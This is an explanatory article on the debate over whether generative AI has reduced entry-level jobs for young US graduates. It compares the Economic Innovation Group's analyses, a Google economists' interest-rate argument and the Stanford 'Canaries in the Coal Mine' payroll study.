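# The Economic Innovation Group in the debate over AI and young graduates' unemployment

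## What happened to young graduates' jobs, and what did the Stanford paper claim?

Recent college graduates in the United States used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers as a whole, and now they have a higher one. Many people blame generative artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind ChatGPT, because it can do some of the writing, coding and clerical work that employers used to give to beginners. In August 2025, three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, gave this idea academic support with "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (the Canaries paper). The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, has published several pieces that question it, some by its own economists and one by guests from Google.

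The graduate figures come mostly from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which calculates them from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The bank counts people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, compares them with all workers aged 16 to 65, excludes current students and averages over three months, according to Poleg's *Graduate unemployment*. Graduの unemployment rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives 5.7% for the last quarter of 2025. The rate was 5.7% again in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to Gaines's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). It fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. That was still a point above the official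 national rate of 4.2% for September, reported in SparkyData's *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap* (2026), though the two series cover slightly different groups.

Averages over several years show a smaller rise. Graduates under 29, a slightly wider group, had average unemployment of 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. Some business leaders had feared a jump in the summer of 2026, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike compared with earlier summers.

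The timing of the reversal and the choice of comparison group make AI a less obvious explanation for these numbers than it looks. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic and more than three years before ChatGPT, although the gap has since grown to the widest on record. The comparison also sets people in their twenties against workers of every age. The New York Fed figures quoted in *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet) put unemployment at 4.8% for recent graduates, 4.0% for all workers, and 7.4% for everyone aged 22 to 27. These figures suggest that a degree still helps a good deal, and that recent graduates have higher unemployment than the average worker because they are young.

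The AI explanation spread anyway in the spring of 2025. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, traces most of the news stories to a New York Fed report that April and a later one from the consultancy Oxford Economics. Oxford Economics put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at close to 6% in April 2025, and its economist called the figures some of the first evidence that AI was eliminating entry-level office jobs. The news site Axios went further with its headline, *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work*.

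### EIG, its guests and the order of events

EIG staff economists Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag wrote the think tank's August 2025 study, and Goldschlag wrote a shorter post with Adam Ozimek, another EIG staff economist, in March 2026. The argument about interest rates came from outside EIG's staff, in a January 2026 guest essay by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet of Google, which sells generative AI. Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, and Iscenko leads work on AI and the economy in his team.

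EIG's archive and the Stanford authors' own publications give this sequence:

- 11 August 2025: Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, report that unemployment has risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.
- 26 August 2025: the Stanford authors issue the first Canaries paper, with a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in exposed jobs.
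- 13 November 2025: Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, revise the figure to 16%.
- 14 January 2026: EIG publishes the Google economists' essay, which blames rising interest rates.
- 9 February 2026: Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, respond on both of the subjects in their title.
- 5 March 2026: Ozimek and Goldschlag argue in EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* that young people without degrees are doing at least as badly as graduates.
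- 12 August 2026: the Stanford authors release a third version, with a shortfall of 19%.

EIG's first study came out 15 days before the Canaries paper, so it cannot be a reply to it. The Google economists replied to the paper's August 2025 version. EIG later changed the 13% in their text to 16% and linked to the November revision.

### Exposure, and three ways to measure work

Both sides rely on AI exposure, a score for how much AI could perform or speed up an occupation's tasks. They use it as a substitute because none of the main data sets in the debate records employers replacing people with software.

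The Stanford paper mainly uses occupation scores from Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who test the same scores, explain that Eloundou's team had human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate whether AI could halve the time needed for each task in an occupation. A task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could do that, as one half if it would also take an image generator or extra software built around the chatbot, and as zero if AI would save little or no time. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks. For example, a hypothetical job with 20 tasks would score (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55, if a chatbot alone could halve the time for eight tasks and a chatbot with added software could do so for another six.

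A high exposure score does not mean that workers are losing their jobs. An accountant who works twice as fast may leave a colleague without a job, or may bring in twice as many clients. The scores also depend on their makers' assumptions. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that one such assumption is that a chatbot can judge its own abilities.

Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure score and divide them into quintiles, from the least exposed (1) to the most exposed (5). On the Eloundou scores, software developers and customer service representatives rank near the top, stock clerks fall in quintile 2, and nursing aides are among the less exposed. EIG's main results use an older index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, with financial examiners and genetic counselors near the top and dancers at the bottom. Quintile 5 in an EIG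 chart therefore doesn't contain exactly the same jobs as quintile 5 in a Stanford chart.

The two sides also count work differently. Three rates matter:

- The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work as a share of those working or looking.
- The participation rate is the number working or looking as a share of the whole group.
- The employment rate is the number working as a share of the whole group.

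If 80 out of 100 young people have jobs, 5 are looking and 15 are doing neither, the unemployment rate is 5 out of 85, or 5.9%, the participation rate is 85% and the employment rate is 80%. If three of the five job-seekers then stop looking, the unemployment rate drops to 2 out of 82, or 2.4%, though nobody has found a job. The participation rate falls to 82%, and the employment rate stays at 80%.

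The Canaries paper counts how many people of a given age firms employ in a given kind of job, and uses none of these rates. A young person missing from that count may be unemployed, in graduate school, or working in another occupation. The 19% shortfall can therefore change a lot without a similar change in the 5.2% unemployment rate.

### How the Canaries paper works

The third version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. It follows firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. ADP matches their job titles to standard occupations, and the authors give each occupation an AI exposure score. They then track headcounts by age group and exposure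 quintile, measuring changes from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

The paper uses a fixed panel of firms because ADP gains and loses clients, and a new client would otherwise look like a burst of hiring. As a result, the main sample contains no new companies and only firms that survived. It also leans toward large employers and occupations with high exposure to AI, so it doesn't represent the US economy as a whole. The paper reports similar results when firms can enter and leave the sample, but that check still covers only ADP's customers.

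The main advantage of the ADP records over the CPS is their size. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in each month, while the CPS reached 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages. When the survey's young workers are divided into five exposure groups, each group is so small that chance variation can hide a real change. Chandar had faced this problem in an earlier CPS paper, which found little overall difference between more and less exposed occupations. Chandar told Thompson in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the ADP records were the main reason the new results differed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* makes the same point about EIG's study, which relied on the CPS.

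Comparing older and younger workers helps test whether exposed occupations were simply in a slump, which should hurt 40-year-olds in those jobs as well as 23-year-olds. In the ADP sample, employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. The test is imperfect because firms often respond to a slump by hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff, which would also produce a gap by age.

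### Three headlines and two measures

The headline number has gone from 13% to 16% to 19%, which looks like one series climbing steadily. It is two.

| Version | Data up to | Headline for ages 22–25 | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% relative decline | Regression estimate, adjusted for firm-level changes |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% relative decline | Regression estimate, adjusted for firm-level changes |
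| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% shortfall | Plain headcounts, no adjustment |

The first two figures come from a regression that compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a company freezes all hiring, both kinds of job are affected, so the comparison removes the effect of the freeze and leaves only the extra decline in the more exposed jobs.

The third figure can be calculated from the change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026, which fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gives 15%. The like-for-like change over the year is therefore from 15% to 19%, and treating it as a rise from 13%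 overstates the deterioration.

Nearly half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Without that growth, the figure would be 11%, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. The two most exposed quintiles of occupations held about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022. Their decline reduced young people's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations added back about 4. Overall, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%. Employment grew in every older age group, so young workers have clearly fallen behind, but more because they missed out on that growth than because of mass job losses.

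Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they switched to the plain comparison because it requires no modeling choices. That is true, and it makes the number easier to check. But the new headline figure no longer adjusts for firm-level changes. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the same revision, discloses that after improvements to the data processing, the adjusted estimates still point the same way but depend more on how the regression is set up. The 19% figure is a more reliable description than the 16% was, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

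The paper found that the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures from those jobs fell at least as much as departures from others, and base pay hardly diverged between the two groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify occupations. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but did not fall similarly where they mostly work alongside it. They regard this pattern, which is weaker among older workers, as their most direct evidence on how AI might be having an effect.

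The Stanford paper presents the young workers' gap as a set of descriptive facts, not as a causal estimate of AI's effect. Its first finding is that there has been no widespread job loss across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% even in the quintile most exposed to AI. The paper also cautions that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson has been a little bolder in interviews, telling Gaines in August 2026 that "AI is not the whole story, but it's part of the story".

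## Did EIG find that AI-exposed workers were losing jobs?

EIG's Eckhardt and Goldschlag found almost no job losses among AI-exposed workers in half a dozen tests using data up to early 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite that result to support their own finding that AI has not caused widespread job loss, and they thank Goldschlag and Ozimek for comments on their paper. The two groups disagree about people in their early twenties. The EIG study is less informative about them because most of its tests follow workers who already have an exposed job and miss graduates who never get one.

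### What EIG tested

Eckhardt and Goldschlag started with the unemployment rate in the CPS. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. It also rose in the three quintiles between them.

That comparison is less reassuring than it looks because, as EIG points out, highly exposed workers have more education, better pay and lower unemployment to begin with. If a slowdown raised every group's unemployment rate by a quarter, a group that started at 2% would see a rise of half a point, and a group that started at 4% would see a rise of a full point. So an ordinary slowdown could produce a smaller rise among exposed workers even if AI were doing them some harm. The figures still make it very unlikely that there was a wave of mass layoffs in exposed occupations before 2025.

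To catch people who had given up looking for work, Eckhardt and Goldschlag also calculated the chance that a worker would be out of the labor force a year later. That chance was lowest for the most exposed workers and had been roughly flat since 2022. They also checked whether exposed workers were moving into other kinds of work. Highly exposed workers change occupation more often than others, but they were doing so less than before the pandemic. Their moves into less exposed occupations had been falling since 2019 and remained well below the 2018 level.

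AI could also eliminate the jobs of workers who aren't exposed to it. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. If AI takes over a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, the firm can give that worker some of the low-skilled work and lay off one of the low-skilled workers. To catch cases like this, they looked at total employment by industry and found that it had grown steadily since the pandemic in the industries with the most exposed workers. They acknowledge that this test could easily miss a fall in hiring of new graduates, who are a small part of any industry's workforce.

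Job losses in a small occupation can also be hard to see in data for a large group. In an EIG podcast in the spring of 2025, Goldschlag contrasted computer programmers, who mostly write and test code, with software developers, who also decide what a program should do. The number of programmers had dropped by 8 or 9% in a year, while the number of developers had barely changed. There were only about 120,000 programmers, compared with 1.6 million developers, so the loss of roughly 10,000 programming jobs barely changes an average for the whole field.

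The study came closest to finding an effect in the information sector, where 27% of businesses used AI in mid-2025, three times the national rate. Employment in publishing surged after the pandemic, then fell back and leveled off. In data processing and computing, it grew until 2023 and then stopped growing. Eckhardt and Goldschlag say that AI at most slowed growth in a few subsectors, and note that the companies may have expanded too fast in 2021 and 2022.

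EIG's researchers caution that exposed workers differ from other workers in so many ways that even a clear gap between them would not show that AI had caused it. They apply this warning to any study that relies on exposure scores, including the Canaries paper. It also limits their own conclusion, since the same differences could hide a real effect.

### Five ways to score an occupation

This result could depend on which occupations count as exposed to AI, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their worker-level tests with five exposure indexes from four research teams.

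The Felten index, EIG's main measure of AI exposure, dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Its makers surveyed roughly 2,000 online gig workers on how closely each of several AI applications relates to each of the human abilities in a Labor Department database. They added up the answers to get a score for each ability, then weighted the abilities by how much each occupation uses them. EIG chose this index because it translates more accurately into the CPS's occupation codes and comes with scores for industries.

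Two more indexes were versions of the Eloundou index, one based on the human raters' judgments and the other on GPT-4's. A fourth index, by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, uses nearly the same formula, but an older OpenAI model rated the tasks, and tasks that need an image generator don't count. EIG used the version that covers only an occupation's core tasks, which can change a score considerably. The hypothetical 20-task job that scored 0.55 on the Eloundou formula had eight tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up and six that also needed extra software. If only ten of the 20 tasks are core, including just two of the eight and two of the six, the score falls to (2 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.30, because AI mostly helps with the side tasks. The fifth index, by Michael Webb, measures how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with the wording of job descriptions, without using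 raters.

EIG found no detectable extra rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025 with three of the five exposure measures. Their unemployment rate rose more than everyone else's with the other two, by about 0.2 percentage points with the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou index and about 0.3 with the Eisfeldt index. Eckhardt and Goldschlag call these differences "really quite small". An extra 0.2 points is two more unemployed people for every 1,000 in the labor force. But it is an average over all ages, and if the whole increase fell on a tenth of the workers, their unemployment rate would rise by two points.

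The GPT-4 version is also the main index in the Canaries paper, as the economics blogger Noah Smith noted in *AI and jobs, again* on Noahpinion. He was reassured that the two teams' results agreed on the one index they shared, but asked the Stanford authors to try other indices, including Felten's and Webb's.

By August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford had tried five alternatives to their main index of AI exposure. One scores how suitable tasks are for machine learning, another draws on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and the other three are the Felten index and two variants of it. On all five, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile was 10 to 13% lower than in November 2022, while it grew in the least exposed quintiles. The fall was 12% on the main index. Three of the alternatives share a method, so the five aren't fully independent checks,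 and Webb's index isn't among them. But using the Felten index, EIG found no extra unemployment among exposed workers and the Stanford team found falling employment among exposed young workers, so the choice of index can't be the main reason the two teams disagree.

Smith also asked why firms would hire more 40-year-old software engineers if AI reduces the need for software engineers. Some group of workers will always do worse than the rest over any three years, Smith argued, and researchers who look for one will find it. It seemed odd to Smith that pay had not fallen along with employment.

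The later Stanford results answer some of these objections. Hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at every age, but so have departures, so the number of older workers can grow without an increase in hiring. The pattern also kept widening for a year after it was discovered, which would be unlikely if it were due to chance, although a lasting cause other than AI could produce the same trend. The Stanford researchers' answer on pay is weaker. They suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, and their records leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly exposed jobs.

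### Graduates who never got the job

Eckhardt and Goldschlag examined young workers and recent graduates separately. Unemployment had been rising slowly in both groups, whether or not their occupations were highly exposed to AI.

The CPS classifies unemployed people by the last job they held, which can put graduates in the wrong exposure group. A computer science graduate who never found a programming job, worked in a café and then lost that job counts as an unemployed café worker, with low exposure to AI. People who have never worked have no occupation and are left out of the chart, but this is a smaller problem because less than 1% of workers aged 22 to 27 have not yet had a job.

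Suppose that out of 100 graduates, 60 used to find AI-exposed jobs and 40 found other work. Employers then cut their hiring for exposed jobs to 50. The ten who miss out go to work in cafés, and two of them later lose those jobs. In EIG's chart, unemployment is still zero among exposed graduates and has risen to 4% (2 out of 50) among the less exposed, even though the rise began with the cut in hiring for exposed jobs.

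A headcount like Stanford's would detect the change, because young people's employment in exposed jobs falls by 17%. But it can also make the change look worse than it is. The graduates who moved to cafés increase employment in the comparison group from 40 to 48. Exposed employment is then 31% below where it would be if it had grown at the same rate, even though only two of the 100 graduates are out of work.

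EIG's tests for leaving the labor force and changing occupation have a similar limitation, because both measure what happens a year later to people who already have an exposed job. If the young workers' gap comes from reduced hiring, as the Stanford paper found, EIG was mostly measuring departures from exposed jobs rather than the drop in hiring that caused the gap.

Goldschlag had another reason to doubt that AI explains graduates' unemployment. He said in the podcast that graduates had begun to lose their advantage over other workers after the 2008 financial crisis, when AI could do far less. He suggested that employers might value a degree less as a signal, that there might be too many graduates, or that graduates might have the wrong skills. This is a good argument against blaming AI for the whole decline, but it doesn't rule out that AI has recently added to an older problem.

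### Survey against payroll records

The two teams also studied different populations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a survey designed to represent the whole country. The ADP sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, restaurants and hotels, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten workers. Neither version of it follows total national employment closely. Official payroll figures grew by 3.1% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the main ADP sample grew by 6.3%. In the version that let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%.

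A further weakness is that job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. The authors fill many of the gaps with a title the same worker held earlier or later. Without this step, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile is still down, but by 8% rather than the main version's 12%, so a third of the decline depends on filling in missing titles.

The CPS samples too few young workers to check the ADP results, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied mainly on the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger annual Census Bureau survey. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed quintile lagged behind growth in the least exposed quintile from 2022 to 2024.

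| Sector | ADP gap (percentage points) | ACS gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

Across all sectors, the national gap is about a sixth of the ADP one, and its margin of error includes zero. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, hardly changes the gap. The difference therefore comes more from which firms are in the ADP records than from which kinds of worker are. One possibility the authors raise is that exposed jobs have moved to firms outside the sample. If a graduate joins a start-up that isn't an ADP client, the payroll records show one fewer young worker even though nobody has lost a job.

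The best evidence for the Stanford side comes from professional, information and financial services, where the ACS, a representative survey, shows almost the same gap as the payroll data. AI use is high in much of these sectors. The ACS estimate is imprecise, with a range from 7 to 35 points, but zero is well outside that range.

In education, health and public administration, by contrast, the ACS shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Part of this 24.5-point gap may be an artifact, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey, which affects how respondents are weighted. Using unweighted counts cuts the gap by about half. It also widens the overall gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of ADP's gap appears specific to its sample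 and warn against applying it to the whole economy. A national gap as small as the one in the ACS would be very hard to see in EIG's unemployment charts.

### More businesses use AI, and the unemployment gap has nearly closed

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's simplest explanation for finding so little effect on employment was that AI was not used widely enough to have one. According to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, only about 9% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025.

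That figure is now out of date. In an EIG post in December 2025, Goldschlag reported that it had reached 10% by September. The Census Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, including marketing and accounting, and the share jumped to 17.3% in November, mostly because of the new wording. Under that wording, the share reached 19.8% in early May 2026, and 39.7% in the information sector, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Businesses had expected a rise of about 4 points over those six months, but the actual rise was 2.5. Growth then picked up, and the share was 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's analysis of the same survey.

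Counting businesses also understates how many people work at firms that use AI, because large employers adopt it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees over six surveys to early October 2026. Later figures may be harder to compare because on October 19 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

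Businesses have not become more likely to report workforce changes as AI use has spread. EIG cited a Census survey in which about 95% of businesses said AI had no net effect on their employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives results from a second round, held from November 2025 to February 2026, in which 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. These answers count against large overall job losses, but they are weak evidence about beginners, because a firm that hired an experienced worker instead of a graduate would correctly report no change.

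The unemployment figures have changed more since EIG's analysis. Three researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, none of whom wrote the Canaries paper, reran EIG's code with data into 2026. They found in *What is really happening to jobs?* that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. The gap between the two groups' increases has shrunk from EIG's 0.64 points to 0.08.

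Nearly all of that narrowing comes from the exposed workers, whose unemployment has risen by about another half a percentage point since EIG's study. The SIEPR researchers think the job market is weakening broadly, since exposed workers are still not doing worse than the least exposed. But one can no longer say that they have clearly done better. Exposed workers also started with lower unemployment, so a similar rise in percentage points is a larger proportional increase for them, which is harder to explain by an ordinary slowdown.

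## Could interest rates explain the fall in entry-level jobs?

Higher interest rates probably explain some, but less than half, of the ground that young workers have lost in AI-exposed jobs. The argument for interest rates comes from *Looking for the Ladder*, a guest essay by Iscenko and Curto Millet that EIG published in January 2026 as part of its American Worker Project. Both work for Google, which has a commercial interest in AI not getting the blame. They claim that AI came too late to have started the decline, and that interest rates started it instead. The first claim has held up much better than the second.

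### Exposed jobs were weakening before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet analyzed more than 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. The data come from Lightcast, which collects advertisements from over 220,000 online sources a day, removes duplicates and assigns each one to an occupation. The two economists sorted the occupations into quintiles by AI exposure, using the same scores as the Canaries paper. Postings in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, but ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November. The peak coincided with the Federal Reserve's first interest rate increases to fight inflation. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022 and had added more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

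They argue that even the decline after ChatGPT's release came too soon for AI to be the cause. The Canaries paper's main examples are software engineers and customer service workers, and almost half of the decline in young people's employment in those jobs had happened by June 2023. Firms would have needed to choose AI over junior staff, rebuild their systems around it and change their hiring in about six months. OpenAI didn't let outside developers build on ChatGPT's model until March 2023, and it released a version for companies, with promises about data security, in August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI to produce goods or services, and fewer than 10% planned to do so within six months.

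But a firm can stop hiring without doing any of this, if a manager leaves a junior job empty because they expect AI to do the work soon. Axios reports that one IT services company told the Fed in the winter of 2025–26 that it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". It is unclear how common this is. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans. Expectations about ChatGPT also can't explain a fall in job postings that began seven or eight months before its release.

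Frank and colleagues found the same early start in different data. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups was claiming benefits. That chance began rising in the exposed groups in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release, when an effect of AI should have grown. (Frank is affiliated with a Microsoft institute and the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs.)

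Benefit claims don't cover graduates who have never had a job, so the team also tracked first jobs in 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already less likely than earlier classes to start in the most exposed occupations. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs of any kind, which suggests a general problem for graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded part of the argument about timing in their reply of February 2026. When they compared jobs within the same firm, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and they concluded that the earlier falls were at least partly due to causes other than AI. This concession covers the months in which Iscenko and Curto Millet thought an AI effect implausible. The argument about slow adoption is much weaker for the decline since 2024, because firms had had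 more time to adopt the technology by then.

The decline began well before 2022. In the August 2026 version of the Canaries paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records going back to 2018 to compare young people's employment in the most and least exposed jobs. Employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because knowledge work was better protected from the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which was roughly gone by November 2022, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level.

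This pre-trend is a problem for both explanations. The relative decline started almost two years before the first rate increase, so neither interest rates nor ChatGPT can have started it. If the decline were only the end of a temporary boom, employment should have returned to its old level and stopped falling, but the decline continued for more than three years. However, the estimate of that old level uses only two years of data, which is a short period for deciding what was normal.

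### What a hiring freeze does to the youngest workers

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general slowdown would show up mainly among people aged 22 to 25. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by 25%, from 400 people to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size, even though firms treat every age the same. The 26-to-30 group, for example, gains 100 people who turn 26 and loses 100 who turn 31, so it still has 500.

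The arithmetic is correct, and it weakens the Canaries paper's comparison between younger and older workers. A smaller but lasting cut in hiring reduces employment more slowly. If firms in the example hired 75 new 22-year-olds a year instead of 100, the youngest group would fall to 375 after one year, 350 after two and 300 after four, and then stop falling. So a gap can widen for years without its cause getting any stronger. In reality employment should level off sooner, because young people change jobs often and firms also hire 23- and 24-year-olds.

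The freeze can create a gap between exposed occupations and other jobs even if it is no worse in the exposed ones. Suppose warehouses hire people from the age of 18 and also stop hiring for a year. Their 21-year-olds turn 22 and replace the 25-year-olds who turn 26, so their 22-to-25 group stays at 400 while the one in the office occupation drops to 300. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognize this problem and respond that employment also diverged by exposure among 18-to-21-year-olds, and in occupations where few workers have degrees. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike in how much they depend on new hires. The figures for 18-to-21-year-olds are noisy, but together the two checks make it unlikely that aging alone produced the gap.

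Aging explains why a cut in hiring hits the youngest group hardest, but not why firms cut hiring. The essay's best evidence on the cause is that postings for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior postings leveled off sooner. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen more. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers at the New York Fed got a similar result with a different exposure measure, although they also used Lightcast's data.

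However, job postings are an imperfect guide to who gets hired. Lightcast infers seniority from the job title and description, and a company may give a junior job to a 30-year-old or never fill it. Iscenko and Curto Millet themselves quote LinkedIn figures showing that hiring fell somewhat more for entry-level jobs. In July 2025, it was 23% below its pre-pandemic rate, compared with 18% for all jobs.

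The ADP payroll records show actual hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on the payroll of a firm where they weren't working the month before, and a separation when someone drops off a firm's payroll. They total each over 12 months and divide by the group's headcount at the start of that period. On this measure, the young workers' gap comes from fewer hires, not more separations.

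This finding rules out a wave of firings as the cause of the gap, but it is consistent with either AI or interest rates as the explanation. A company that expects AI to do junior work and a company that can no longer afford to expand would both hire fewer beginners and keep their existing staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees, so the pattern may not be the same everywhere.

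### Are AI-exposed jobs sensitive to interest rates?

Interest rates can explain the gap only if they hurt exposed jobs more than other jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that rates did so because exposed jobs are concentrated in certain sectors. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They describe these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty. A software company that relies on investors' money to grow, for instance, may stop hiring when that money becomes more expensive. Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite research showing that recessions block young people's usual routes into better jobs, because firms stop recruiting from one another and fewer people quit.

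But the essay doesn't measure how strongly exposed occupations respond to interest rates. It relies partly on a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner, who found that rate changes have a larger effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. That paper came out before ChatGPT, and the jobs that older technology could automate are not necessarily the ones generative AI can do.

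The essay also points out that postings for exposed jobs fell more than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason. This shows that exposed jobs are somewhat sensitive to economic shocks, but not that they are sensitive to higher interest rates, since the Fed was cutting rates at the time. The larger drop in postings also doesn't match the ADP records, where hiring fell less in exposed jobs than in others during the pandemic.

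The Stanford team tested the theory with occupation-level data from Zens and his coauthors, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had suggested. In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. The team then split occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half. In both halves, young people's employment fell more in the most AI-exposed occupations than in the average occupation.

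In their August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also run a regression that controls for interest-rate exposure. Without the control, at firms with records since 2018, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the quintile most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed quintile between November 2022 and June 2026. With it, the fall was 17.8 points. At firms with records since 2021, the control makes slightly more difference, reducing the gap from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

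These results don't settle the matter, because the measure of rate exposure has serious weaknesses. It is based on changes in monetary policy before 2020 and mostly captures their effects on industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss much of what the 2022 rate increases did to knowledge workers. It is also less detailed than the AI scores and doesn't distinguish between younger and older workers. If the measure barely registers a software company's loss of funding, controlling for it will barely change the estimate, even if that loss had a large effect. The test is evidence against the idea that jobs exposed to AI are especially sensitive to rates in the usual way, but it can't rule out an unusual effect on office jobs in 2022.

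Frank and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion using the Fed's interest rate itself. As the rate rose, the gap in unemployment risk between AI-exposed and other occupations narrowed. When they left the rate out of their model, exposed workers appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. That effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed the rate's effect to vary with AI exposure.

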